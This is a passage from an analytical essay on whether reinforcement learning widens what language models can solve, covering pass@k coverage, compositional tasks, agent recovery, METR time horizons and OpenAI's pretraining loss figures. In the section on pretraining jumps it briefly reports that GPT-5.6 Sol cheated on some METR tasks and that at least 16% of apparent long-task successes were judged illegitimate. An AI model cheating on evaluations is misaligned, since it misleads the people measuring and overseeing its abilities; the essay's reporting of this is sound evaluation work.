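The models gained 226 problems and lost 38, the reverse of the pattern in ProRL. Chance alone would not produce this imbalance, but a token limit might. The DeepSeek model in the last row scored only 15.2% on MATH500 before training, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 94.0% for an older and slightly smaller DeepSeek model. A limit that cut off most of its answers would explain the low score, but Cai and colleagues don't state what limit they used. In Yang's tests, with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, most of the change in pass@1 came from how often models finished their answers within the limit.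 Some of the 226 gains may therefore be problems that the starting model could have solved with more tokens. This is less of a concern for the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, which write shorter answers.

Their pass@1 figures also need checking, since the paper gives both 63.9% and 46.1% for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

With this method, only Qwen3-8B kept improving throughout training. Of the 1,948 training problems, the number it failed in every attempt fell from 88 to 71, 58 and then 48. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 113 in every attempt at the start, 41 after the first round and 45 after the third. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped improving early.

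### Fifty solutions to one problem

Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, applied a similar approach to a single AIME 2025 problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had failed 4,096 times in a row. They fine-tuned the model on 50 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, after which it solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts. After 50 steps of GRPO with groups of 512 rollouts, it solved the problem 80% of the time.

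To check that the model hadn't just memorized the answer, the researchers changed the numbers in the problem to create eight harder variants. The fine-tuned model already solved some of these occasionally, and another 80 steps of reinforcement learning raised its success rate on them above 80%.

The large groups were important because, at a success rate of 7 in 512, a group of 8 attempts contains a success only about 10% of the time, while a group of 512 contains seven on average. But 50 steps at that size used 25,600 long attempts at a single problem, and the resulting success rate was still below 90%.

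The researchers also applied the method to 4,700 probability and counting problems using an even smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters. The method collects more solutions for problems the model hasn't solved and runs reinforcement learning only on those it has begun to solve. On the MATH500 problems of this type, the starting model scored 24.7%. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score to 20.8% and fine-tuning alone to 23.2%, while the full method raised it to 40.7%. Since these are single-attempt scores on 54 problems, they don't show how much coverage changed.

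Both this method and that of Cai and colleagues trained the model on another writer's solutions before reinforcement learning, which is distillation on a small scale. In the AIME experiment, the distillation produced the first successes and reinforcement learning made them frequent, as the limit argument describes. Cai and colleagues didn't test their models with fine-tuning but no GRPO, so we can't tell from their results which stage added the coverage.

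A comparison by Wu and colleagues suggests that the fine-tuning was responsible for the newly solved tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by fine-tuning it on solutions and another with DAPO, using the same problems. Fine-tuning maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

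The small number of solutions may matter more than their source. Even the developer of the strongest model could pay experts to write 50 solutions to a problem, though it would still have to know which problems to pay for.

Adding partial solutions or hints to the training prompts has had less effect. Yang compared two RL models trained this way, QuestA and KnowRL, with their starting models. Yang looked for physics and mathematics problems that one model in each pair solved in at least half of its eight attempts and the other got wrong all eight times. QuestA gained one such problem and lost none, while KnowRL gained three and lost four.

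### Why the set of reachable tasks can move

GRPO samples rollouts from the current model, so the base model's success rate on a task determines only whether the first few updates can learn from it. If other training later raises the model's success rate, the model can start solving the task partway through the run.

An invented example shows how many rollouts this can save. The base model solves task A with p = 0.1, task B with p = 0.0001 and task C with p = 0.0000001. A 95% chance of finding a success on C directly would take about 30 million rollouts. But suppose that mastering A raises B to 0.05, and mastering B raises C to 0.02. The same chance of a success on each task then takes 29 rollouts for A, 59 for B and 149 for C. A tester who gave the base model 10,000 attempts at C would almost certainly record it as out of reach, even though the model could learn to solve it in an ordinary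 training run.

Step 4 of the limit argument, that reliability after training follows the base model's coverage, is therefore no longer justified. It can still be true that a task stays unsolved if no version of the model samples a success on it during training. Step 1 also needs correcting when training gives partial credit, because a model can then learn from differences among failures.

The example depends on transfer from one task to the next, which is unpredictable. Practice on pattern matching let the model solve the HAS puzzles, but equally hard practice on binary numbers did not. When Yang trained a model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out test. That run was short, so the result doesn't rule out transfer in longer ones.

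*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that transfer can occur when more accurate single steps make long chains of steps achievable. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. ProRL is well suited to testing that idea, and its second release solved no more tasks than its first.

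The same mechanism can put tasks out of reach, as seems to have happened with locked prompts. Programs that learn games by playing against themselves mostly avoid this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and one side wins, whereas a fixed set of mathematics problems stays just as hard when the model is weak.

### What would settle the question

A decisive counterexample would require giving the base model enough attempts before training to rule out rare successes, a generous token limit, and an answer format it knows. Eight attempts are far too few. In Yang's check of apparent physics gains, the starting models solved 87 of 121 problems when given 56 more attempts. Even 256 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

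The training run should also start from a base model that was never trained on another model's reasoning, so that any new ability must come from pretraining or reinforcement learning. The tasks should be ones that people want done, because a toy puzzle may be learnable in ways that harder work is not.

| Case | Before and after training | Enough attempts? | Clean base? | Practical interest? | Reinforcement learning alone? |
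|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second release, 48 gained tasks | no success in 1,024 to 16,384 attempts; then at least one | yes for most | no | some | yes |
| Sun and colleagues, HAS puzzles | no success in 128 attempts per problem; then nearly 100% | only for the family as a whole | no | little | yes, with partial credit |
| Cai and colleagues, 226 gained problems | no success in 256 attempts; then at least one | no | one model of five | yes | no |
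| Chen, Gao and Wu, one AIME problem | no success in 4,096 attempts; then 80% | yes | no | one problem | no |

None of the cases passes every test. The HAS result is the strongest evidence against the limit argument, because the model went from almost certain failure to near-perfect success without seeing any worked solutions. It is also the only case in which reinforcement learning alone produced high reliability, rather than an occasional solution, on tasks with no observed successes beforehand. But 100 test problems are too few to confirm even 99% reliability, since a model that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of solving all of them.

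## Long tasks: when each step is within reach but the whole is not

A model can fail a long task on every attempt even if it often gets each step right. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the base model succeeds at each one half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail every attempt in a test that allows 1,024. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the whole task 82% of the time. This looks like boundary expansion when measured on whole tasks, even though training only sharpened the model's performance on steps it could already do.

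Readers of the Tsinghua study raised this objection soon after it came out. In one version, a task has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 35% of the time. It completes the whole task in about 0.003% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for a model that gets each step right 99.98% of the time.

If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q^n:

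| Steps | Whole task at 50% per step | Whole task at 90% per step | Needed on each step for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 99.90% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 99.95% |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10^30 | 0.003% | 99.99% |

If a task has ten times as many steps, a model's error rate on each step must be about ten times lower to keep the same overall reliability. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, a model needs to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

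In the limit argument, coverage is a property of whole tasks. On long tasks, coverage of individual steps may matter more, because a base model that never completes the task may still complete each step often enough for post-training to reinforce it.

### A much higher ceiling, but still a ceiling

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do, it can't supply a step that the base model never takes, and a longer task has more places where it may need such a step. Suppose that 1% of steps stay out of reach after training, and that a task consists of 100 steps drawn at random. Only 37% of tasks will avoid all the missing steps, so the model can't score above 37% even if it does everything else perfectly. To raise that ceiling to 99%, the share of missing steps has to fall to 0.01%. The ceiling is much higher when the base model has to cover only the individual steps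 rather than the whole task, but high reliability on long tasks still depends on very rare gaps in coverage.

In practice, GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. In the 20-step example, it would sample about 131,000 groups of eight attempts for each success. The average group would contain 80 correct steps, but GRPO couldn't reinforce any of them.

Training can begin with shorter tasks. At 50% per step, a model completes a three-step task one time in eight, and about two-thirds of groups contain a success. If practice on such tasks raises each step to 90%, the model completes the 20-step task 12% of the time, and training on that task can then produce reward directly. This curriculum works only if reliability on short tasks carries over to long ones.

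### Composing string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or sorting the letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so that the model could not infer from pretraining what each one did. First they showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and collected its correct solutions to single-function problems. They then fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the definitions removed, which forced it to memorize the functions.

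The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the definitions still hidden and a reward only for the correct output. One copy of the model trained on single functions and another on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems nested up to eight functions and used functions that the second stage had left out.

The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. It scored below 25% on pairs, although 90% accuracy on each of two independent steps would give 81%, and it scored close to zero on three or more functions. The copy trained on pairs scored 64% on pairs, 27% on three functions and about 15% on four. Before this training, the model had scored about 5% on three functions and 1% on four.

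So the model had lacked more than reliability on single steps. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors on three-function problems. Of the responses from the copy trained on single functions, more than half ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. After training on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

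The gain also grew with more attempts. On five-function problems, a model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs beat the model it started from by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as in the Tsinghua study. Yuan and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, attribute the Tsinghua result to the base models' good coverage of the tasks tested.

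Composition carried over to another task, the number puzzle Countdown. A copy of the model that had also learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and a copy with the same preparation solved 35% after reinforcement learning on strings alone. A copy that had never learned those basics failed completely.

This is good evidence against a limit set by coverage of whole tasks, but the model is still far from reliable. If its 64% on pairs came from independent steps at 80% each, it should have scored 51% on three functions and 41% on four. Its actual scores were about half that or less. The strings can grow from one step to the next, which may make later steps harder. For example, one function wraps every character in double angle brackets, turning one character into five. Llama's pretraining data also almost certainly included nested function calls, so nesting was probably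 not new to it.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids that last problem by starting from a small model whose pretraining distribution is fully known. The paper reports that after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

### Practice on parts and practice on wholes

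Other experiments confirm that practice on separate steps is a poor way to teach long tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree, and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but barely helped with sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

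The gap was widest when the model had to build several branches separately and then merge them. All the models performed the single operations involved almost perfectly. On the full problems, the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. The copy trained on full problems did much better, though its score also declined sharply.

The same approach works on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the next. Training on chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three well above the level reached by training on the original, separate problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

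It is less clear how much composition a model must have seen before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with relabeled numbers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five parts. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part problems, but otherwise did not improve at all, even though it could already do the individual parts.

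They note that their result seems to conflict with the string experiment. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on pairs, which their model sometimes solved, whereas the arithmetic model had to begin with at least three parts and may have had too few successes to learn from. Ma and Anand (2026) also report a negative result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In models of up to 32 billion parameters that wrote short programs, reinforcement learning maintained the depth of composition that fine-tuning had taught but did not extend it.

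The limit is firmer when a model lacks some of the skills that a task combines. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only in models that had learned enough of the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar for solution methods. Some of their problems asked for an unknown starting value, which is easiest to find by working backward from the result. A model that had learned only to work forward solved 10.7% of the longer of these problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. A model that had learned both methods improved from 27.1% to 94.1%.

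Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give the clearest example of the missing reward. They taught a small transformer chains of one and two string operations, then applied GRPO to chains of five. The model never produced a correct chain, even when they doubled the number of tokens it could generate, so it never received a reward.

They then had the model answer each step separately, joined its answers into full solutions and briefly fine-tuned it on them. Only 77% of these solutions were correct, but GRPO then improved the model steadily. No stronger model or human supplied the answers, so this was not distillation. But the researchers had to specify the steps, which a developer may not know for a real task.

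Even with this method, knowing every part separately wasn't enough. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues taught a 2-billion-parameter model 119 text-processing commands, then trained it to join some of them into longer programs while it kept practicing all of them individually. It got 88% of new programs right when all their commands had appeared in the longer programs it trained on, and 46% when none had. For long tasks, then, coverage has to include combining a step with others as well as the step itself.

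### When a final reward can pick out the right steps

A final reward doesn't identify which steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when training can find them anyway. In their simplified model, a solution has S steps, and at each step the model chooses one operation from a fixed list. For any operation at any step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

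ρ = P(success | the model chooses the operation) / P(success | it chooses another)

On average, an update makes an operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose ρ is at least 1 + α for every correct choice and below 1 for every wrong one, and that this stays true as the model improves. Barzilai and colleagues proved that training then reaches a failure rate of at most ε after a number of updates on the order of

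(1 + 1/α) · S² · log(S/m) / m²

Here m is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest initial chance of making a correct choice at any step. Doubling the length of the solution roughly quadruples the bound, whereas the chance of an accidental success shrinks exponentially with length. Once ε is the smaller number, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the bound by about 100. Since this is an upper bound, training may need fewer updates.

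The formula counts only updates, so it leaves out most of the search. In this setup, the algorithm samples until an attempt succeeds and only then makes an update. For the 20-step task with a 50% chance of success at each step, it would still need about a million attempts to find a solution with no mistakes.

The search becomes much easier if an attempt can still succeed after a mistake. If each wrong choice only halves the chance of a correct answer, the 20-step task succeeds about once in 315 attempts instead of once in a million. The correct choices also keep a clear advantage, with α at least 1, so training can identify them.

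Some problems lack this help. In a parity problem, the model has to find which bits in a string affect the answer, and any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time by chance. The model is rewarded often, but the rewards carry almost no information about which choices were correct. For 20 bits, α is about 1 in 500,000 if the base model chooses at random.

The quality of the base model can also determine which solution training finds. In an example from the same paper, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model adds two digits. Two 1s are always correct. Two 2s are correct only if the prompt is 1, and one of each is always wrong. Let p be the base model's chance of writing 1 at each step. Choosing 1 at either step leads to success with probability p, because the other digit must also be 1. Choosing 2 leads to success with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore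 favors 1 only if p is above 1/3.

A base model that starts with p = 0.35 succeeds every time after training, while one that starts with p = 0.30 learns to write 2s and succeeds half the time. Before training, both succeed on about 33% of attempts, so pass@1 would not distinguish them. The weaker model initially writes the fully correct answer in 9% of attempts, but training removes that answer. As with Yang's locked prompts, training may not keep the right solution even when the base model covers it.

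Like Liu's model of strategies, this theory fixes the list of operations in advance. But in this theory, training can combine those operations into sequences that the base model would almost never produce, so the model can become able to solve more tasks without learning new operations.

### Search agents and PASS@(k,T)

In each round, an agent takes an action such as a web search and reads the result before choosing the next action. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) proposed PASS@(k,T), a version of pass@k that limits each attempt to T rounds. T matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so extra attempts can't make up for a limit of one search.

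Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on the same 200 questions, one with GRPO and the other by fine-tuning on expert solutions. Each test question came with ten paragraphs to search. Every model had 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds in each attempt.

On 100 two-hop questions, where the second search depends on the first, the starting model solved 77 and the GRPO model solved 81. The GRPO model gained five questions that the starting model had missed and lost one that it had solved. This is weak evidence of expansion, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. On 100 comparison questions, which need two independent searches, the GRPO model again gained five and lost one. On 100 mathematics problems without search, it gained three and lost three.

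The comparison with fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Nine two-hop questions were solvable only by the GRPO model and one only by the fine-tuned model, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while the GRPO model produced 46. In Yang's controlled runs on mathematics, fine-tuning preserved more variety than GRPO, so neither method is always better for coverage.

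Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains to a reweighting of strategies that the base model already had. This is sharpening, which fits poorly with their claim that training enlarged the set of questions the agent could ever solve. Sixty-four failures are also too few to show that the agent could not have solved the gained questions before training. The agent did not become more reliable either, since its single-attempt score on two-hop questions fell from 36.3% to 33.5%.

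### Longer tasks and recovery from mistakes

In a larger study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: crossing a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), writing programs over several turns (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The trained models continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew, provided each attempt had enough turns. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate within eight attempts, before and after GRPO.

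| Task | Full number of turns | With a quarter of the turns | With all the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0% → 31.9% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8% → 31.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
| BFCL | 24 | 4.8% → 3.8% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8% → 27.0% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

Training made the 4-billion-parameter model better at recovering from mistakes, rather than more reliable at each step as the simple arithmetic suggests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the original model and the trained version in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained version did better in only 43% of situations on the grid and 47% in programming, but it did better in about two-thirds of situations when the researchers inserted a mistake first. Starting from such mistakes, it finished 51% of grid tasks, compared with 39% for the original model, and 38.5% of programming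 tasks, compared with 23%.

Learning to recover from mistakes can greatly increase how often an agent completes long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task in 0.003% of attempts. If it learns to notice nine out of ten of its mistakes, undo them and try again, each step ends correctly 98.9% of the time. The agent then completes the task in 33% of attempts, even though its first try at each step is no better than before. It needs about 110 turns on average instead of 100, so a tight limit on turns would remove the benefit.

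The study also suggests why extra attempts may not let the base model catch up. On a set of command-line tasks, the base model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own, but these small differences added up over a whole successful attempt. The trained model gave its own successful attempts a probability about e^228 (roughly 10^99) times as high as the base model did. This ratio greatly overstates the gap in ability, because it depends on the exact wording of the reasoning, and many other attempts would also have solved the task. Even the base model's own successful attempts were e^26 times as probable under the trained model as under the base model.

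Developers can make the gains less dependent on spare turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns it had left. When the agent had only a quarter of its turns at test time, this method raised success by an average of 7.5 points over ordinary training. It did not lower success when the agent had all its turns.

Recovery can't help with a mistake the agent can't undo, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deleted database with no backup. If a task has 100 steps where mistakes can't be undone, the agent still needs 99.99% reliability on each one to succeed 99% of the time. In these experiments, ordinary training made the agents' first choices slightly worse.

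## Evidence from frontier models on what sets the pace of nines

The last step of the limit argument is that pretraining sets the pace at which nines arrive. If so, each new pretraining run should bring a jump in how reliably the models that companies sell complete tasks of a fixed length, such as those that take a skilled person an hour. Between runs, reliability should level off, because reinforcement learning would soon reach the limit of what the base model covers.

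Outsiders could do little to check this while developers kept their pretraining results private. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Other groups had already measured how well the finished versions of many of these models handle long tasks.

### Flat loss, longer tasks

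Pachocki measures log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss. OpenAI computed it on held-out text from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91. That is about as much uncertainty as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year for more than three years, until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

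Cotra and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that also measures time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The table lists pretraining loss alongside horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and METR's later data. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-4 comes from *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

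| Model | Pretraining loss | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 5 minutes |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | little different from GPT-4 | 5.9 hours |

The horizon grew about 100-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with nearly the same pretraining loss, whereas step 5 predicts a leveling off. Progress across the industry also sped up in this period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of benchmark scores to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

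The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, though, because o3 writes long reasoning before it answers and GPT-4o does not. OpenAI could also have mid-trained on data unlike its own code, and this measure might barely detect the added coverage.

The loss figures have problems too. The held-out set is small, and the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, though the blog doubts that it is. If pretraining improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the figures suggest, step 5 would be more plausible.

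### The same curves at 80% and 99%

A 50% success rate is far below the first nine. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, read from the same fitted curve of success against task length. *METR Benchmarking*, a page on the website Metavert, lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The last column below extends each curve to 99%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
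|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.4 minutes |

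METR's curve is logistic, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, and going from 50% to 99% multiplies them by 99, which is 4 to the power 3.31. So

H99 = H50 / (H50/H80)^3.31

where H50, H80 and H99 are the three horizons. METR does not publish a 99% figure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. The last column is only what the fitted curve implies, and even the 50% figures are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

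Still, the 80% column is enough to test step 5 at a success rate above 50%. GPT-4's 80% horizon must have been shorter than its 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5.2's 80% horizon was 66 minutes, more than 18 times as long, with little change in pretraining loss. Between pretraining improvements, therefore, models became much more reliable at the 80% level as well as more likely to succeed occasionally.

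METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar and expects the same at higher levels. If so, the curves imply a rough pace for nines. Multiplying the odds of success tenfold at a fixed task length adds about one nine once a model is already fairly reliable, and it requires the horizon to grow by a factor of (H50/H80)^1.66. H50/H80 ranges from about 4 to 10 in the table, so the horizon has to grow between 10-fold and 46-fold. In METR's current fit, horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, which works out to one nine every 14 to 23 months.

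The equal spacing comes from the shape of the curve that METR chose to fit, so it doesn't support Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same work. Nobody has checked whether real agents follow that curve up to 99%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gives some reason to doubt it. Its 50% horizon was 2.4 times as long as its predecessor's, but its 80% horizon was only 1.4 times as long, so the extrapolated 99% horizon shrank. The intervals are wide enough that this could be noise.

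### Has better pretraining brought a jump?

The other half of the prediction is harder to test. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2 on METR's tasks at either level, but the intervals overlap heavily and the big drop in loss came later in the year.

By then METR's tasks had become too easy. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. METR's file has no horizon for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It did not consider any of these figures robust. Cheating also affected earlier figures. In a review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged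 at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki connected lower loss with new abilities, writing that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This fits the idea that better pretraining widens coverage. But proving a new theorem takes only one correct proof among many attempts, so these results are weak evidence of reliability. A jump in the 80% horizon would be much better evidence, but METR's tasks can't currently show one.

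### Consistency and coverage in agents

An agent could reach an 80% horizon by completing each task of that length four times out of five, or by completing 80% of the tasks every time and the rest never. METR runs each model six times per task, and its results for GPT-5 fall between these two cases. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

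If further training made GPT-5 perfect on every task it had completed at least once, its success rate at this length would rise from about a half to about two-thirds, still short of the first nine (90%). The remaining third of tasks would need new coverage, or at least more sampling, since a task that GPT-5 failed six times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 39%. Six straight successes also prove little, because an agent that completes a task 90% of the time will succeed six times in a row more than half the time.

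Studies that repeat each task are less encouraging than the horizon trend. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton-led paper that counts consistency as one part of reliability, reports that reliability has improved only slightly despite recent gains in capability. So consistency seems to have risen more slowly than average accuracy. This is compatible with the similar trends in METR's 50% and 80% horizons, because an agent can lengthen its 80% horizon by solving new kinds of task without becoming more consistent on the others.

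Another 2026 experiment tested 10 models on 396 tasks over 23,392 episodes, covering four bands of duration and three kinds of work. The decline with task length depended heavily on the kind of work. A score for graceful degradation fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering as tasks got longer, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Ranking the models by reliability produced quite a different order from ranking them by capability, especially on long tasks. The strongest models also had the highest rates of "meltdown", up to 19%, because they tried ambitious plans that sometimes spiraled out of control. Adding a memory system worsened performance on long tasks for all 10 models.

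A better-pretrained model might therefore attempt more and fail in less predictable ways. METR's horizons also come almost entirely from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they may not apply to a developer who has other tasks in mind.

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, its horizon on METR's tasks should grow much faster for a single attempt (pass@1) than for at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8), which measures coverage. In 2025 a reader of the Tsinghua study tested this by recalculating METR's graph with pass@8. Between GPT-4 and o1, the pass@8 horizon grew only slightly less than the ordinary one. The reader estimated that if reinforcement learning alone had produced the longer horizons since 2023, pass@8 would have improved barely half as much as pass@1.

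The reader called this a quick and dirty check. The small difference could be noise, Claude 3.7 did worse than o1, and a proper version would use the models that led on pass@8 at each date instead of pass@1. Pass@8 may have grown because o1 had a better base model than GPT-4 or because reinforcement learning helps more on long tasks or in larger models, or the way the metrics scale might distort the comparison.

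OpenAI's loss figures have since made the first explanation less likely. Faisal reports a loss between 0.902 and 0.904 for o1, barely below GPT-4's 0.91. The long-task explanation remains possible. It holds that small improvements on each step make it possible to complete whole tasks that the base model almost never would have. Eight attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't have completed these tasks given hundreds.

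### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

Even if reinforcement learning (RL) drove most of the progress up to 2025, it may not continue to. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL's gains had taken little compute only because developers started with almost no RL training.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME problems against the logarithm of compute, one for RL training and the other for inference, when the model answers questions. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL slope is about half as steep, the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this, with accuracy rising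 from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. He used an existing estimate that a 100-fold increase in training compute, the usual step between numbered GPT models up to GPT-4, is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six means that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to match one such step.

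Increasing RL compute tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, raises total training compute by less than a tenth. But xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the model's RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. From there, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

Ord's charts stop well short of high reliability, and he takes their straight lines to be the middle of a longer S-curve. If that curve is logistic and reaches 100%, going from 90% to 99% would take about 2,900 times as much RL compute, or 54 times as much inference compute. If it levels off below 99%, no amount of either would get there.

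Ord also held that pretraining had stalled while models kept improving, which agrees with the loss figures OpenAI published a year later. This could mean that pretraining doesn't set the pace, or that reinforcement learning (RL) gave a one-time boost on top of pretraining and progress will depend on pretraining again once that boost runs out. One forecast based on METR's data reflects the second view. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

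The one-time boost is the best defense of step 5 against the flat loss of 2023 to 2025. But under this defense, step 5 applies only to the long run and no longer implies that every nine has to wait for better pretraining. The defense also works only if RL methods don't improve much.

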